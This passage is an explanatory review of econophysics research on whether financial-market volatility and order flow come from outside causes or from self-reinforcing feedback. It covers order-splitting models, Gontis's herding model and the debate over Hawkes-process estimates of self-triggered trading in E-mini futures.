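correlation ≈ (N<sup>a−2</sup>/a) τ<sup>−(a−1)</sup>

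At a = 1.5, quadrupling the number of orders in progress halves the correlation at every long lag but doesn't change how slowly it fades.

Lillo and colleagues could not observe whole orders, so they used trades that London dealers had arranged privately as a stand-in, assuming that traders split these less often. For 20 stocks combined, the private trades had an exponent of 1.59, from which the model predicts that correlation fades with an exponent of 0.59. The measured average was 0.57. The model also predicts that correlations fade faster in stocks whose private trades have a higher exponent, but Lillo and colleagues did not find this when they compared individual stocks.

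A proper test required data that identified the traders. Sato and Kanazawa (2023), in *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory in market-order flow?*, obtained nine years of orders from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, from 2012 to 2020, with account identifiers. They classified traders as splitters if their sequence of buys and sells was too regular to be random. Typically, a quarter of traders were splitters, and they sent about 80% of market orders. The exponent a was mostly between 1 and 2. For Toyota shares in 2020 it was 1.62, which predicts a correlation exponent of 0.62. Across stocks and years, the measured correlation exponents closely followed a − 1, which the earlier comparison in London had failed to show.

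This is the best-tested quantitative prediction of the outside-orders view, but the test has two weak points. Sato and Kanazawa corrected a bias in their measured correlation exponents with a formula based on the model they were testing, although they report that the uncorrected values were also consistent with the model. They also treated an unbroken run of purchases by one trader as a single large order, so their method would count a trader who kept buying because the price kept rising as someone carrying out one large order.

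This result is about the direction of orders, while the bursts described earlier are in the size of price moves. In a version of the model where the number of large orders varies, Lillo and colleagues found that this number also has a long memory, so the time it takes to complete a large order rises and falls slowly. They suggest that this might help explain the long memory of volatility, but their model contains no prices. Even the link from order direction to price direction is difficult to explain, because predictable orders lead to unpredictable returns. *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox* (2026) still starts from the splitting model to address that puzzle.

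### Breaks that look like memory

Some apparent long memory may come from shifts in the typical size of price moves, without any day's move influencing another's. Suppose the typical daily move is 1% for 1,000 days and then, after a change in the economy or in trading rules, 2% for the next 1,000. Within each period, the size of one day's move is unrelated to the size of any other day's. But days that are ten days apart nearly always fall in the same period, so over the whole record large moves tend to follow large moves. Most pairs of days 100 days apart also fall in the same period, so the correlation at a lag of 100 days is still about 90% of the correlation at ten days.

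Econometricians call such a change a structural break. Gould and colleagues note that several standard estimators falsely detect long memory in processes that only switch between regimes. They also cite a 2011 study in which Axioglou and Skouras concluded that the apparent long memory of orders in London came from traders changing their strategies once a day.

An analyst can check for this by measuring the correlation separately within each stable period. If the correlation disappears, the slow decay came from the breaks. This would remove one argument for feedback, but it wouldn't show that the breaks came from outside. In Lux and Marchesi's model, for example, strategy switching produces the breaks, so the breaks come from feedback. The daily changes in London might likewise come from large orders that traders finish by the end of the day.

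### Whether the orders are really external

The main objection to treating order flow as an outside cause is that traders watch prices and each other, so long runs of selling that look like outside pressure may be partly feedback.

The usual reply is that order splitting creates long runs of buying or selling without imitation. Tóth, Palit and colleagues (2011), in *Why is equity order flow so persistent?*, tested this on six London stocks from 2000 to 2009, using codes that identify the exchange member behind each order. About 75% of the correlation between one market order and the next came from pairs placed by the same member. If investors had been herding and had chosen their brokers at random, the figure would have been about 6%. A simulation in which investors tended to share a broker with the people they imitated produced a higher figure, but still one below that in the data.

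Traders in London did seem to react to each other. After an order that changed the price, other members were slightly more likely to trade against it than with it, which tends to steady the price. Tóth and colleagues could measure these effects only over a few hours, and they accept that investors herd over longer periods.

Later work supports the reply but qualifies it. *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (2025) concludes that a large order may trigger much less further trading than the overall correlation between orders suggests. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) accepts the Tokyo result but notes that the directions of different large orders are also correlated. The original model rules out this correlation, which could come from imitation or shared news.

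Some cryptocurrency markets make it possible to tell these apart because they record every trade on a public blockchain with the sender's account. Bai (2026), in *Herding or Racing?*, examines a week of trading in 2024 on one such exchange, Uniswap. The correlation was 0.81 between successive trades from the same account and only 0.04 between successive trades from different accounts. Pairs from different accounts still contributed 65% of the total correlation, because they made up 97.5% of successive trades. Bai shows that this large share is misleading as a sign of herding, which is how earlier researchers had read it.

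On a second exchange, which runs an order book for bitcoin contracts, different accounts did trade alike, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.69. Bai trained a model to predict the direction of each order using only data from Binance, another exchange, which leads bitcoin prices. Removing the predicted part eliminated 73 to 84% of the shared movement between accounts. Orders in the same block, the batch in which a blockchain records trades, were also strongly correlated, even though neither trader could have seen the other's completed trade. Most of these traders were racing to respond to the same price on Binance, so the common cause was outside the exchange Bai studied, though it would be inside a system that included Binance.

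The London and Tokyo records don't show why an investor decided to place a large order. Once a fund has decided to sell in 1,000 pieces, the later pieces need not be a reaction to anyone, but the decision to sell may have been a reaction to the previous week's prices.

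## A model in which herding and outside noise are both needed

Vygintas Gontis, a physicist at Vilnius University, and his colleagues combined the two views in a model with separate terms for herding and outside noise. They could switch off either term and see which features of real markets the model no longer reproduced. Gontis and Kononovicius presented the first version in *Consentaneous agent-based and stochastic model of the financial markets* (2014). Gontis and colleagues simplified it in 2015, and Gontis examined the components of the simplified version in 2016.

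### How traders switch groups

The model has three groups of traders. Fundamentalists trade on value, as in Lux and Marchesi's model. Optimists always buy, and pessimists always sell. Gontis calls both optimists and pessimists chartists, but unlike Lux and Marchesi's chartists, they don't follow price trends.

Traders change groups mainly by copying others. The switching rule comes from the economist Alan Kirman, who published it in 1993 and drew on studies of ant colonies. A trader moves to group j at the rate

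h(ε + N<sub>j</sub>)

where N<sub>j</sub> is the number of traders already in that group and h is the strength of imitation. The number ε stands for the trader's tendency to switch without any influence from others, expressed as the number of group members who would exert the same pull.

In the fitted model, ε is 1.1 for chartists who might become fundamentalists. If there are 500 fundamentalists, imitation accounts for 500/501.1, or 99.8%, of the switching rate. If only one is left, imitation accounts for less than half. So ε matters mainly when a group is almost empty, and it keeps the market from getting stuck with everyone in the same group.

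A group's pull grows with the number of its members, so adding traders to the market does not average out the swings. Lux and Alfarano identified this growing pull as the extra assumption in herding models. Gontis and colleagues justify it by supposing that traders influence each other when they trade in pairs.

For a very large market, the rule becomes an equation for n<sub>f</sub>, the share of traders who are fundamentalists:

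dn<sub>f</sub> = s[(1 − n<sub>f</sub>)ε<sub>cf</sub> − n<sub>f</sub>ε<sub>fc</sub>] dt + √(2s n<sub>f</sub>(1 − n<sub>f</sub>)) dW<sub>f</sub>

The first term pulls the market towards a mix of chartists and fundamentalists that depends on ε<sub>cf</sub>, which applies to chartists becoming fundamentalists, and ε<sub>fc</sub>, which applies to the reverse. The second term is the random effect of copying, where dW<sub>f</sub> is a small, normally distributed step. Time t is measured in units of 1/h, and s is the speed of trading.

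Optimists and pessimists copy each other in the same way, but H times faster. Their mood ξ is the number of optimists minus the number of pessimists, divided by the number of chartists. It runs from −1, when all are pessimists, to 1, when all are optimists:

dξ = −2sHε<sub>cc</sub>ξ dt + √(2sH(1 − ξ<sup>2</sup>)) dW<sub>ξ</sub>

Here ε<sub>cc</sub> is the own-initiative term for switches between optimism and pessimism. The speed of trading rises with x, the ratio of chartists to fundamentalists:

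s = (1 + cx)<sup>2</sup>, where x = (1 − n<sub>f</sub>)/n<sub>f</sub>

Gontis and colleagues chose the square because trading activity in real markets is roughly proportional to the square of absolute returns. More trading gives traders more chances to copy each other, so a market with many chartists also changes faster. The endogenous feedback in this model is therefore imitation rather than selling in response to a price fall.

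### From the mix of traders to price moves

Fundamentalists' net demand is n<sub>f</sub>(ln P<sub>f</sub> − ln P), where P is the price and P<sub>f</sub> is fundamental value. Chartists' net demand is r<sub>0</sub>(1 − n<sub>f</sub>)ξ, where r<sub>0</sub> is the weight of a chartist's orders. The two cancel when

p = ln(P/P<sub>f</sub>) = r<sub>0</sub>xξ

The price is therefore far from value when chartists are numerous and mostly agree. But the model does not use changes in p as its returns. It uses p only to set the volatility σ, and multiplies that by noise:

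r = σω, where σ = b(1 + a|p|)

The noise ω is drawn anew for each short window from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The factor b follows the market's regular daily pattern.

Two invented markets illustrate this. In both, 70% of chartists are optimists, so ξ is 0.4. In the table, b, a and r<sub>0</sub> are 1 and c is 0.7.

| Fundamentalists | Chartist ratio x | Log-price p | Volatility σ | Trading speed s |
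|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 14.4 |

With fewer fundamentalists, typical moves are almost twice as large and trading is five times as fast. The direction of each move still depends only on ω, so a market full of optimists is no more likely than one full of pessimists to rise in the next minute.

Gontis and colleagues fitted these values:

| Parameter | Value |
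|---|---|
| ε<sub>cf</sub>, chartist to fundamentalist | 1.1 |
| ε<sub>fc</sub>, fundamentalist to chartist | 3 |
| ε<sub>cc</sub>, between optimist and pessimist | 3 |
| H, relative speed of mood changes | 1,000 |
| h, strength of imitation | 0.3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per second |
| a, effect of p on volatility | 1 |
| c, effect of chartists on trading speed | 0.7 |
| Exponent of trading speed | 2 |
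| Shortest return window | 1/390 of a trading day |

The shortest window corresponds to one minute of trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). On the model's clock, which treats a trading day as 24 hours, 1/h is about 3,900 trading days, or 15 years. The corresponding time for mood is about four days. Both processes speed up when there are many chartists.

### Why herding alone gives the wrong spectrum

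A simpler version with just fundamentalists and chartists shows why Gontis added noise. In that version, x itself stands for the absolute return. When x is large, its probability density falls as x<sup>−λ</sup> and its power spectrum follows 1/f<sup>β</sup>. Writing k for the exponent of trading speed and ε for ε<sub>cf</sub>, the exponents are

λ = ε + k + 1

β = 1 + (ε + k − 2)/(1 + k)

With k = 2 and ε = 1, the density exponent λ is 4, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls with an exponent of 3, as in real markets. But β is 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33, while the measured values are near 0.7 for slow swings and 0.3 for fast ones. Halving the frequency multiplies the power by 2.5 in the model, compared with about 1.6 and 1.2 in the data.

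Other parameter values would not help. The two formulas combine to give β = 1 + (λ − 3)/(1 + k), so β is above 1 whenever λ is above 3. With k = 2, lowering β to 0.7 would require λ = 2.1, which would make extreme moves far too common.

Dividing the chartists into optimists and pessimists gives the spectrum two exponents, as in real data, but both are still too high. Gontis concluded that a model built only on herding lacked something essential.

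However, the failure is specific to this family of equations. It shows that the model needs another source of fast variation, which could in principle be another group of traders who react to each other within seconds.

### Adding one component at a time

Gontis tested the full model by starting with the chartist ratio x and adding the other components one at a time. For one-minute returns, x alone produces the power laws in the distribution and the spectrum. Adding the noise ω smooths the distribution slightly and flattens the spectrum at high frequencies, because the noise changes completely from one minute to the next while volatility barely moves. Adding mood swings leaves the distribution almost unchanged but smooths the transition between the steep and flat parts of the spectrum. For daily returns, noise and mood swings also change the exponents at low frequencies.

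He then did the same for volatility return intervals, with thresholds from 1.5 to 15 standard deviations. With x alone and one-minute returns, the intervals follow a 3/2 power law at every threshold. The probability density of an interval τ falls as τ<sup>−3/2</sup>, so the chance of an interval longer than τ falls as 1/√τ.

The same law applies to a game in which a player wins or loses $1 on each coin toss. The chance that the player's running total has never returned to zero is about 8% after 100 tosses and 0.8% after 10,000. Similarly, once the chartist ratio crosses a threshold, it may cross back almost at once or not for a very long time.

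Outside noise cuts off the longest intervals between large moves. Suppose volatility stays at 1 for a long time and the threshold is 2. Without noise, no large move would occur until volatility doubled. With noise, the return exceeds the threshold in about 4.6% of minutes, so large moves come every 22 minutes on average. With a threshold of 5, the noise would produce a large move only about once in 1.7 million minutes. This fits Gontis's finding that the cutoff is strong at low thresholds and almost disappears at high ones. Adding mood swings and the daily pattern barely changed the one-minute intervals.

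Noise has more influence on daily returns. Even without noise, daily sampling distorts the 3/2 law at the longest intervals. Adding noise distorts it more and gives the intervals nearly the same distribution at every threshold. Mood swings distort it further, although the law still partly holds at a threshold of five standard deviations. Gontis and colleagues explain that, for long windows and high thresholds, volatility alone can no longer reach the threshold, so a large move requires unusually large noise.

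The best evidence that both components matter is that short waits tend to follow short waits, a pattern Yamasaki and colleagues found in real markets. Gontis and colleagues could reproduce it only with both slow herding and noise. Noise alone would make successive waits independent. Herding alone would too, because x is back at the threshold whenever a wait ends, and its next step depends only on its current value. When noise hides a slowly changing volatility, a short wait suggests that volatility is high, and it will probably still be high during the next wait.

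This argument requires a slow component and a fast one, but it would hold equally well if bunched news drove the slow component and traders' reactions drove the fast one.

### Comparison with real markets

In 2016 Gontis compared the model with daily returns of six NYSE stocks, which he normalized and pooled. At four thresholds, the intervals in the model closely matched those in the data, except for some difference at 2.5 standard deviations. He reports that the model fails at low thresholds, where moves are too small to belong to the power-law tail. He thinks a better treatment of trading activity within the day might help.

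The 2015 comparison was broader, covering 26 NYSE stocks minute by minute, several exchange rates, and 145 years of monthly S&P 500 data, all with the same parameter values. Gontis and colleagues set those values to match the distribution and spectrum of returns and then checked the return intervals, so the intervals are at least a partial test of the model. In the monthly data they found no sign that short intervals follow short intervals, and in the model this memory also disappears when noise dominates.

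But they chose nine parameters by comparing graphs by eye, and they report no margins of error. They argue that this works better than formal fitting for matching many features at once. Comparing by eye also makes it hard to know how many other values would do just as well.

The 2014 version suggests that quite different parameter values can also fit the data. It set ε<sub>cf</sub> at 0.1 instead of 1.1, H at 300, and h more than three times as large as in the later version. The same set of values fitted stocks in New York, Warsaw and Vilnius. Gontis and colleagues attribute the later changes to a simpler formula for trading speed.

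The choice of noise matters even more, because it changes where the model's extreme moves come from. In 2014 Gontis and Kononovicius found that heavy-tailed noise fitted the New York data much better than normal noise. That noise had a tail exponent of 3, so it could have produced market-like tails even without herding. The 2015 version also fits well, but it uses normal noise, so its heavy tails have to come from herding.

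### Does volatility really have a long memory?

Every process in the model is memoryless, meaning that its next step depends only on its present state. Gontis therefore looked for a test to distinguish such a process from one with true long-range dependence.

Gontis and Kononovicius (2017), in *Burst and inter-burst duration statistics as empirical test of long-range memory*, measured how long volatility stays above a threshold (a burst) and how long it stays below. For a single memoryless process, these durations follow the 3/2 law, a power law with exponent 3/2. For fractional Brownian motion, a standard model in which each step is correlated with all earlier ones, the exponent is 2 − H<sub>u</sub>. The Hurst exponent, H<sub>u</sub>, measures how fast the process spreads out over time and equals 0.5 when steps are uncorrelated.

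Gontis and Kononovicius used ten years of one-minute returns for the euro against the dollar, smoothed to remove fast noise. The spectrum gave a Hurst exponent of 0.2, for which fractional Brownian motion would have a duration exponent of 1.8. The measured durations instead followed the 3/2 law over a wide range. They take this as evidence that the long memory of volatility is only apparent.

The smoothed data also support the model because their spectral exponent at low frequencies was 1.4, close to the 1.37 that the two-group formula gives for ε = 1.1. We would expect this if a slow process of this kind lay beneath fast noise. But smoothing removes fast reactions among traders as well as outside orders, so it doesn't show what the noise is.

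Later the same year, a second article, *The consentaneous model of the financial markets* (Gontis and Kononovicius, 2017), weakened the test. It repeated the component-by-component experiment with burst durations. The chartist ratio alone produced the 3/2 law, but the law disappeared when noise was added and the result was smoothed, as is done with the real data. Adding mood swings moved the results further from the law, and adding the fixed daily pattern of trading restored it.

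Gontis and Kononovicius still consider the model a strong argument that the memory is spurious, because it matches the data without having memory. But they acknowledge that the 3/2 law identifies a memoryless process only when there is a single source of variation. In the full model, the law depends partly on trading hours, which are neither herding nor noise.

Order flow gave a different result. Gontis (2020), in *Long-range memory test by the burst and inter-burst duration distribution*, studied the order books of Apple, Amazon, Google, Intel and Microsoft during 48 trading days in 2012 and 38 in 2020. He measured the imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders as their difference divided by their total. The durations had an exponent of about 1.3, which implies a Hurst exponent of 0.7 and true long memory. The exception was Google in 2020, with a Hurst exponent of about 0.6.

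This seems to conflict with the original model, in which the noise is supposed to represent order flow but has no memory. The two results are compatible if prices already reflect the predictable part of order flow and the noise represents only the unpredictable part. But then the noise would represent only part of what outside traders do.

The evidence for true memory is also uncertain. Kazakevicius, Kononovicius and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the nature of the long-range memory phenomenon in socioeconomic systems*, tested common measures of memory on artificial data with heavy-tailed jumps. They concluded that researchers need new methods for data that do not follow a normal distribution, which would include order sizes.

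### What makes the noise exogenous

In this model, "exogenous" only means left out of the herding equations, so Gontis never had to measure whether the noise comes from outside the market. The component experiment shows that the model needs a fast, memoryless component separate from herding. The results would be exactly the same if ω represented market makers reacting to each other within a minute.

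*A unified theory of order flow, market impact, and volatility* (Muhle-Karbe, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues, 2026) divides orders into core orders, which traders place for their own reasons, and reaction orders, which respond to other trades. In its model, core orders produce the persistent part of the balance between buying and selling, and reaction orders produce the memoryless part. This is nearly the reverse of Gontis's model, where the slow part is traders' reactions to each other and the memoryless part comes from outside.

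The comparison is inexact because Muhle-Karbe and colleagues analyse the direction of orders, while Gontis analyses the size of returns. Their core orders also include trend following, which is a response to past prices. But their model fits data from 40 stocks well, which shows that neither slowness nor lack of memory is enough to identify a cause.

The same doubt applies to the slow part of Gontis's model. Kazakevicius and colleagues describe an older model from the same research group, in which the time between trades changes slowly under random outside disturbances. It leads to the same type of equation as the herding model, with the same power laws, so this type of equation can represent either imitation or outside disturbances. To tell which is right, a researcher would have to observe traders switching strategies and find out what they had seen beforehand.

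### Why the model gives no percentages

In the model, herding's contribution to market swings changes constantly, so a is not herding's share of them, although Gontis and Kononovicius described it as the relative input of endogenous noise. The herding term is a|p|, which is 0.4 in one market in the earlier table and 1.6 in the other. Herding sets only the size of moves, so the model's price would never change without ω.

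The deeper problem is that volatility and noise are multiplied together. Suppose volatility is either 1 or 4, the size of the noise is either 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Volatility of 4 | 4 | 8 |

The move of size 8 would have been 2 with low volatility, so high volatility seems to account for 6. It would have been 4 with low noise, so high noise seems to account for 4. These add up to 10, more than the entire move.

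Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln|r| = ln σ + ln|ω|

If volatility and noise are independent, their variances on this logarithmic scale add. In the example, volatility accounts for 80% of the variance on that scale and noise for 20%. For the moves themselves, volatility accounts for 70% of the variance and noise for 22%, and the remaining 8% requires both.

With real data, the share of variance attributed to volatility also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. For normal noise, the variance of ln|ω| is π<sup>2</sup>/8, or about 1.23. If an analyst measured a total variance of 1.70, volatility would account for the remaining 0.47, or 27%. With the heavy-tailed noise from the 2014 version, which has a log variance of about 1.47, volatility would account for only 14%. Minutes without a price change are another difficulty, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In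 the Vilnius stocks that Gontis and Kononovicius used, more than 90% of one-minute windows had no trades.

An analyst could avoid assuming a shape by measuring how ln|r| correlates across time windows. If the noise is independent from one window to the next, any correlation must come from volatility. The correlation would show how much of the variation persists and for how long, but not why, because the method would count bunched news as volatility and very fast reactions among traders as noise.

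The model is more useful for predicting the effect of weakening one of its parts. Halving a, the effect of herding on volatility, would reduce σ from 2.6 to 1.8 in the market with few fundamentalists, but only from 1.4 to 1.2 in the calmer one. Reducing the noise by 30% would shrink moves in both markets by the same 30%. A measure that weakens the effect of herding should therefore reduce volatility by a larger percentage in bursts than in calm periods. Researchers could test this by experiment without first deciding what percentage of the swings herding causes.

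## Can self-triggered trading be measured from the record of trades?

Gontis's model gives no percentage for feedback, but a different, widely used model does. It uses only the times of trades or price changes and ignores the size of price moves. If these events trigger one another, they should cluster in time, and more triggering should produce stronger clustering. Two groups applied this idea to the same futures contract over nearly the same years. One concluded that the self-triggered share of price changes rose from about 30% to over 70%, and the other that it was close to 100% throughout.

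### Events that trigger events

The statistician Alan Hawkes published the model in 1971, and seismologists use it to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a Hawkes process, the expected number of events per second at time t is

R(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t<sub>i</sub>)

The background rate μ covers events that arrive from outside. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times t<sub>i</sub>. Each one raises the rate by an amount given by the function φ, called the kernel, which fades over time. Without these boosts, events would arrive independently, as a Poisson process.

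The whole boost from one event, added up over time, is the average number of further events that it directly triggers. This is the branching ratio:

n = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> φ(t) dt

An invented market has a background rate of 0.2 events per second. Each event raises the rate by 0.8 per second at first, and the boost decays exponentially, with 37% left after one second. The boost adds up to 0.8 events, so n is 0.8. In 100 seconds, about 20 events arrive from outside. They trigger about 16 more, which trigger about 12.8 more, and so on. The sum has the same form as the loop multiplier 1/(1 − g), so each outside event starts a family with an average size of 1/(1 − n). That is 5 here, which makes about 100 events in total. One event in each family comes from outside, and the other n/(1 − n), on average, are triggered. Dividing the triggered events by the family size gives n, so when n is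 below 1 it is also the endogenous share of all events, which here is 80 out of 100.

The loop's gain g was based on dollar amounts, but n is based on numbers of events. If triggered price changes are smaller than outside ones, n overstates how much of the price movement comes from feedback.

At n = 1, each event triggers one more on average, and researchers call the process critical. Above 1, activity can grow without limit. Weakening traders' reactions calms a market much more when n is just below 1 than when it is lower. A cut of one tenth in every reaction shrinks the average family from 5 events to 3.6 if n is 0.8, but from 100 events to about 9 if n is 0.99.

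The equation describes events without identifying who traded. When a fund splits a purchase into 100 trades, they arrive in quick succession, and an analyst who fits the model will count most of them as triggered. So order splitting alone can make n high, even if no trader reacts to any other.

### An estimate that rose with algorithmic trading

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to E-mini S&P 500 futures, a heavily traded contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. Their events were 24.3 million changes in the mid-price, the average of the best buying and selling offers, from January 1998 to August 2010. They split the data into windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes and found the background rate, branching ratio and speed of decay that made the observed event times in each window most probable. They assumed an exponential kernel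 and a constant background rate within each window.

The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000. It rose to 0.6 by late 2002 and to 0.7 by the end of 2006, then stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. The background rate showed no similar rise. Filimonov and Sornette concluded that since 2007 more than 70% of price changes had resulted from earlier price changes. They linked the increase to high-frequency trading, which was rare in the early 2000s and made up an estimated 60% or more of US trading in 2009.

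The estimate also differed between two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, after a rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt, n stayed in its normal range. In the flash crash of 6 May, n rose to 0.95 from an average of 0.72.

Filimonov and Sornette tested whether a busier market looks more self-exciting merely because more happens in it. They kept the number of price changes on each day but placed them at random times. The estimates from the randomized data fell far below those from the real data, so the amount of activity alone does not explain the real estimates. But randomizing the times also removed any rise and fall in activity within the day, so the test cannot rule out bursts from outside as the explanation.

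The model fit short periods much better than long ones. It failed a test of fit in 0.12% of 10-minute windows, 12.6% of 30-minute windows and more than half of one-hour windows. Filimonov and Sornette attributed the higher failure rates in longer windows to activity that changes over the day.

### The same contract with n close to 1

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud objected that a 30-minute window misses slow reactions. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), they analysed the same contract in two-month windows. They used a kernel that fades as a power law, so an event can still have a small effect weeks later. They adjusted for the average daily pattern of activity but otherwise kept the background rate constant.

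The estimate of n was close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. The main change was that the shortest reaction delays shrank, at roughly the rate computers got faster.

Hardiman and colleagues then tried to explain the earlier result. They simulated markets in which n was always 1 and only the speed of reactions increased, and analysed them with an exponential kernel in 30-minute windows. The estimates of n were below 1 and rose steadily, much like those of Filimonov and Sornette. In the simulated market of 1998, many reactions came too late to fall within the window, but by 2010 more fell inside it. The two groups therefore agree that reactions within half an hour have increased, but disagree about whether total feedback has.

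A theoretical argument also supports n = 1. In a Hawkes process with a constant background rate, the correlation in activity, summed over all time lags, equals the average event rate divided by (1 − n)<sup>2</sup>. Market activity appears to have long-range dependence, which would make this sum infinite, and a stable process can produce an infinite sum only at n = 1.

At n = 1, the average event rate, μ/(1 − n), can be finite only if μ is zero. Outside events would then make up a vanishing share of the total, even though the market reacts to scheduled announcements every week. Hardiman and colleagues accept something close to this, writing that endogenous events overwhelm those related to news. They also acknowledge that no detailed mechanism explains why markets should be so precisely at the critical point. The argument's weak step is assuming that slowly fading correlation comes from triggering,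 since structural breaks can also produce it.

### Independent events that look critical

In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied with a long list of ways the fitting can go wrong.

One of Filimonov and Sornette's objections looks weaker than the rest. For March and April 2001, they found two very different fits, a better one with n = 0.08 and a worse one with n = 1.11, and argued that Hardiman and colleagues had settled on the worse one. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, answered that the better fit describes a flaw in the data. Exchanges send out price changes in bundles, and spreading a bundle's events over a single millisecond creates runs that never happened. This answer is convincing because the better fit implies reactions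 within about 0.3 milliseconds, while Filimonov and Sornette themselves showed that the recorded times were uncertain by half a second or more before 2009.

Long gaps between price changes are a more serious problem. Real data contain a few that are far longer than the model predicts. Filimonov and Sornette simulated a process with n = 0.7 and replaced 1% of its gaps with gaps twice as long as the longest original gap. The estimate of n rose to about 0.98 with a power-law kernel but hardly changed with an exponential one.

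Their most damaging tests concern changes in the background rate. When they joined two simulated periods that both had n = 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40%, the estimate for the combined record was 0.9. With a 60% difference, it was 1. In the real futures data, the number of price changes per day varies by a factor of two to five within two months.

They then simulated data with no triggering, so the true n was zero. For each real trading day from 1998 to 2012, they generated independent events at a constant rate that matched that day's number of price changes. When they joined the days and fitted the model to two months at a time, the estimate of n was close to 1 for almost the whole period. Leaving out unusually short trading days lowered the estimate, but it stayed above 0.8, and near 1 after 2007. The standard test of fit did not reveal the error.

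On a busy day many events come close together, and if the model's background rate cannot change, the only way to fit them is to assume that they triggered each other.

Independent events could not reproduce some details of Hardiman and colleagues' results, such as how slowly their kernel fades. But a second simulation produced a similar kernel. It had a true n of 0.3, a ten-second memory and a background rate that changed from day to day, yet its estimated n was often above 1.

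Adjusting for the average day does not remove surges caused by news. On 18 September 2007, the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75% when investors expected 5%, and trading surged at around two in the afternoon. An average day has no such surge, so the two-month method would count much of it as feedback. Filimonov and Sornette leave out days with scheduled economic announcements for this reason.

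These results show that the two-month method gives a value near 1 whether or not any triggering takes place, so its result is weak evidence either way. The real n could still be close to 1. The simulations assume that each day's level of activity comes from outside, but losses on one day can make the next day busier.

### A shortcut from the mean and variance

Hardiman and Bouchaud proposed a simpler method that needs only the number of events in each of many equal time windows and does not require choosing a kernel.

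The windows must be much longer than the reactions, so that nearly every family falls inside one window. If outside events arrive independently, a window of length W contains μW families on average. Family sizes vary a lot. If each event triggers a random number of others, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean n, the average size is 1/(1 − n) and the average of the squared size is 1/(1 − n)<sup>3</sup>. The count in a window then has

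mean = μW/(1 − n)

variance = μW/(1 − n)<sup>3</sup>

Dividing the variance by the mean leaves 1/(1 − n)<sup>2</sup>, which gives the estimator:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

Suppose the mean count is 100 and the variance is 2,500. The square root of 100/2,500 is 0.2, so n is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The invented market has this variance because 20 families start every 100 seconds and the average squared family size is 125, and 20 × 125 = 2,500. If all events were independent, the variance would equal the mean and the estimate of n would be zero.

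Windows that are too short split families and make n look smaller. In the invented market, where the true value is 0.8, the estimate would be about 0.45 with one-second windows, 0.74 with ten-second windows and just under 0.80 with 100-second windows. Slower reactions also lower the estimate. With 30-second windows, it would be 0.78 if each boost faded over one second, as in the original example, and 0.62 if each faded over ten seconds, though the true value would still be 0.8.

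Hardiman and Bouchaud found this pattern in the futures data. With windows fixed at 30 seconds, their estimate of self-triggered trading rose over the years, as in the 2012 study. When they halved the window length every 18 months to keep up with faster trading, it stayed roughly constant. For 2010, the estimate approached 1 as the windows grew longer.

But longer windows also include more outside variation, such as the difference between a quiet day and the day of an interest-rate decision. Hardiman and Bouchaud say that they attribute this slow variation to the Hawkes process itself, and that their conclusion holds only if Hawkes processes represent markets exactly. Real markets, they add, may well be more complicated. Their method doesn't require choosing a kernel, but it still assumes a constant background rate.

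### The same numbers without any feedback

Now suppose that no event triggers another. All traders follow the same outside signal, and the signal makes them more active in some windows than in others. Within any one window, their trades are independent. If M is the expected count in a window, the variance of the actual count is

variance = average of M + variance of M

The first part is the random variation of independent events, and the second comes from the signal. If M has a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,400, the count has a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,500. The estimator again gives n = 0.8, even though the true value is zero.

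A simple signal is enough, such as M being 51 in half of the windows and 149 in the other half. An analyst who plotted the counts would then notice two clusters, but if the signal varied more smoothly, the clusters would not be visible.

The exact times of the trades may not help either. In the invented market with feedback, correlation in activity fades by 63% in five seconds. This takes longer than any single boost lasts because reactions set off further reactions. A shared signal whose swings fade over the same five seconds can produce the same correlation at every time lag. Finer features may still differ, but to use them the analyst has to know what form the boosts and the signal take.

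The shared signal could be, for example, a news feed, the price on another exchange, or a single AI model that many traders use. It could even arise within the market itself. In Gontis's model, slow herding changes activity across the whole market without any one trade triggering the next.

### Letting the background rate vary

Later researchers tried to solve the problem by estimating changes in the background rate along with n. Lallouache and Challet (2014), in *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, studied euro-dollar trades from January to March 2012. Currencies trade around the clock, so their data had fewer sudden breaks than data from a stock exchange. They required each fit to pass three statistical tests.

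For single hours, a constant background rate and a two-exponential kernel worked well, with an average n of 0.64. The whole-day fits used a background rate that changed linearly between six points in the day. Those that passed the tests had an n of about 0.8, but they passed one test only narrowly. For two consecutive days, no kernel passed all three tests, except in one case.

They also fitted two power-law kernels to whole days, first with a background rate that could vary and then with a constant one. The values of n were 0.81 and 0.83 with the varying rate, and 0.92 and 0.93 with the constant rate. Assuming a constant rate therefore raises the average family from about 5 or 6 events to about 13. None of these four fits passed all the tests, so the comparison shows how much the assumption matters but doesn't establish the true value of n. The best-fitting kernels never had the highest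 n.

Lallouache and Challet also found that n changes during the day. At lunchtime, slower reactions weakened, but those within a fraction of a second did not. They suggest this is because algorithms keep trading while people take a break. A model with one fixed kernel would not capture this change.

Even when the background rate varies, the standard model assumes that outside events arrive independently of each other, given that rate. *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (Wheatley, Filimonov and Sornette, 2014) relaxes this assumption by letting the waits between outside events follow a wider range of distributions. Outside events can then bunch together without the model treating the bunches as feedback.

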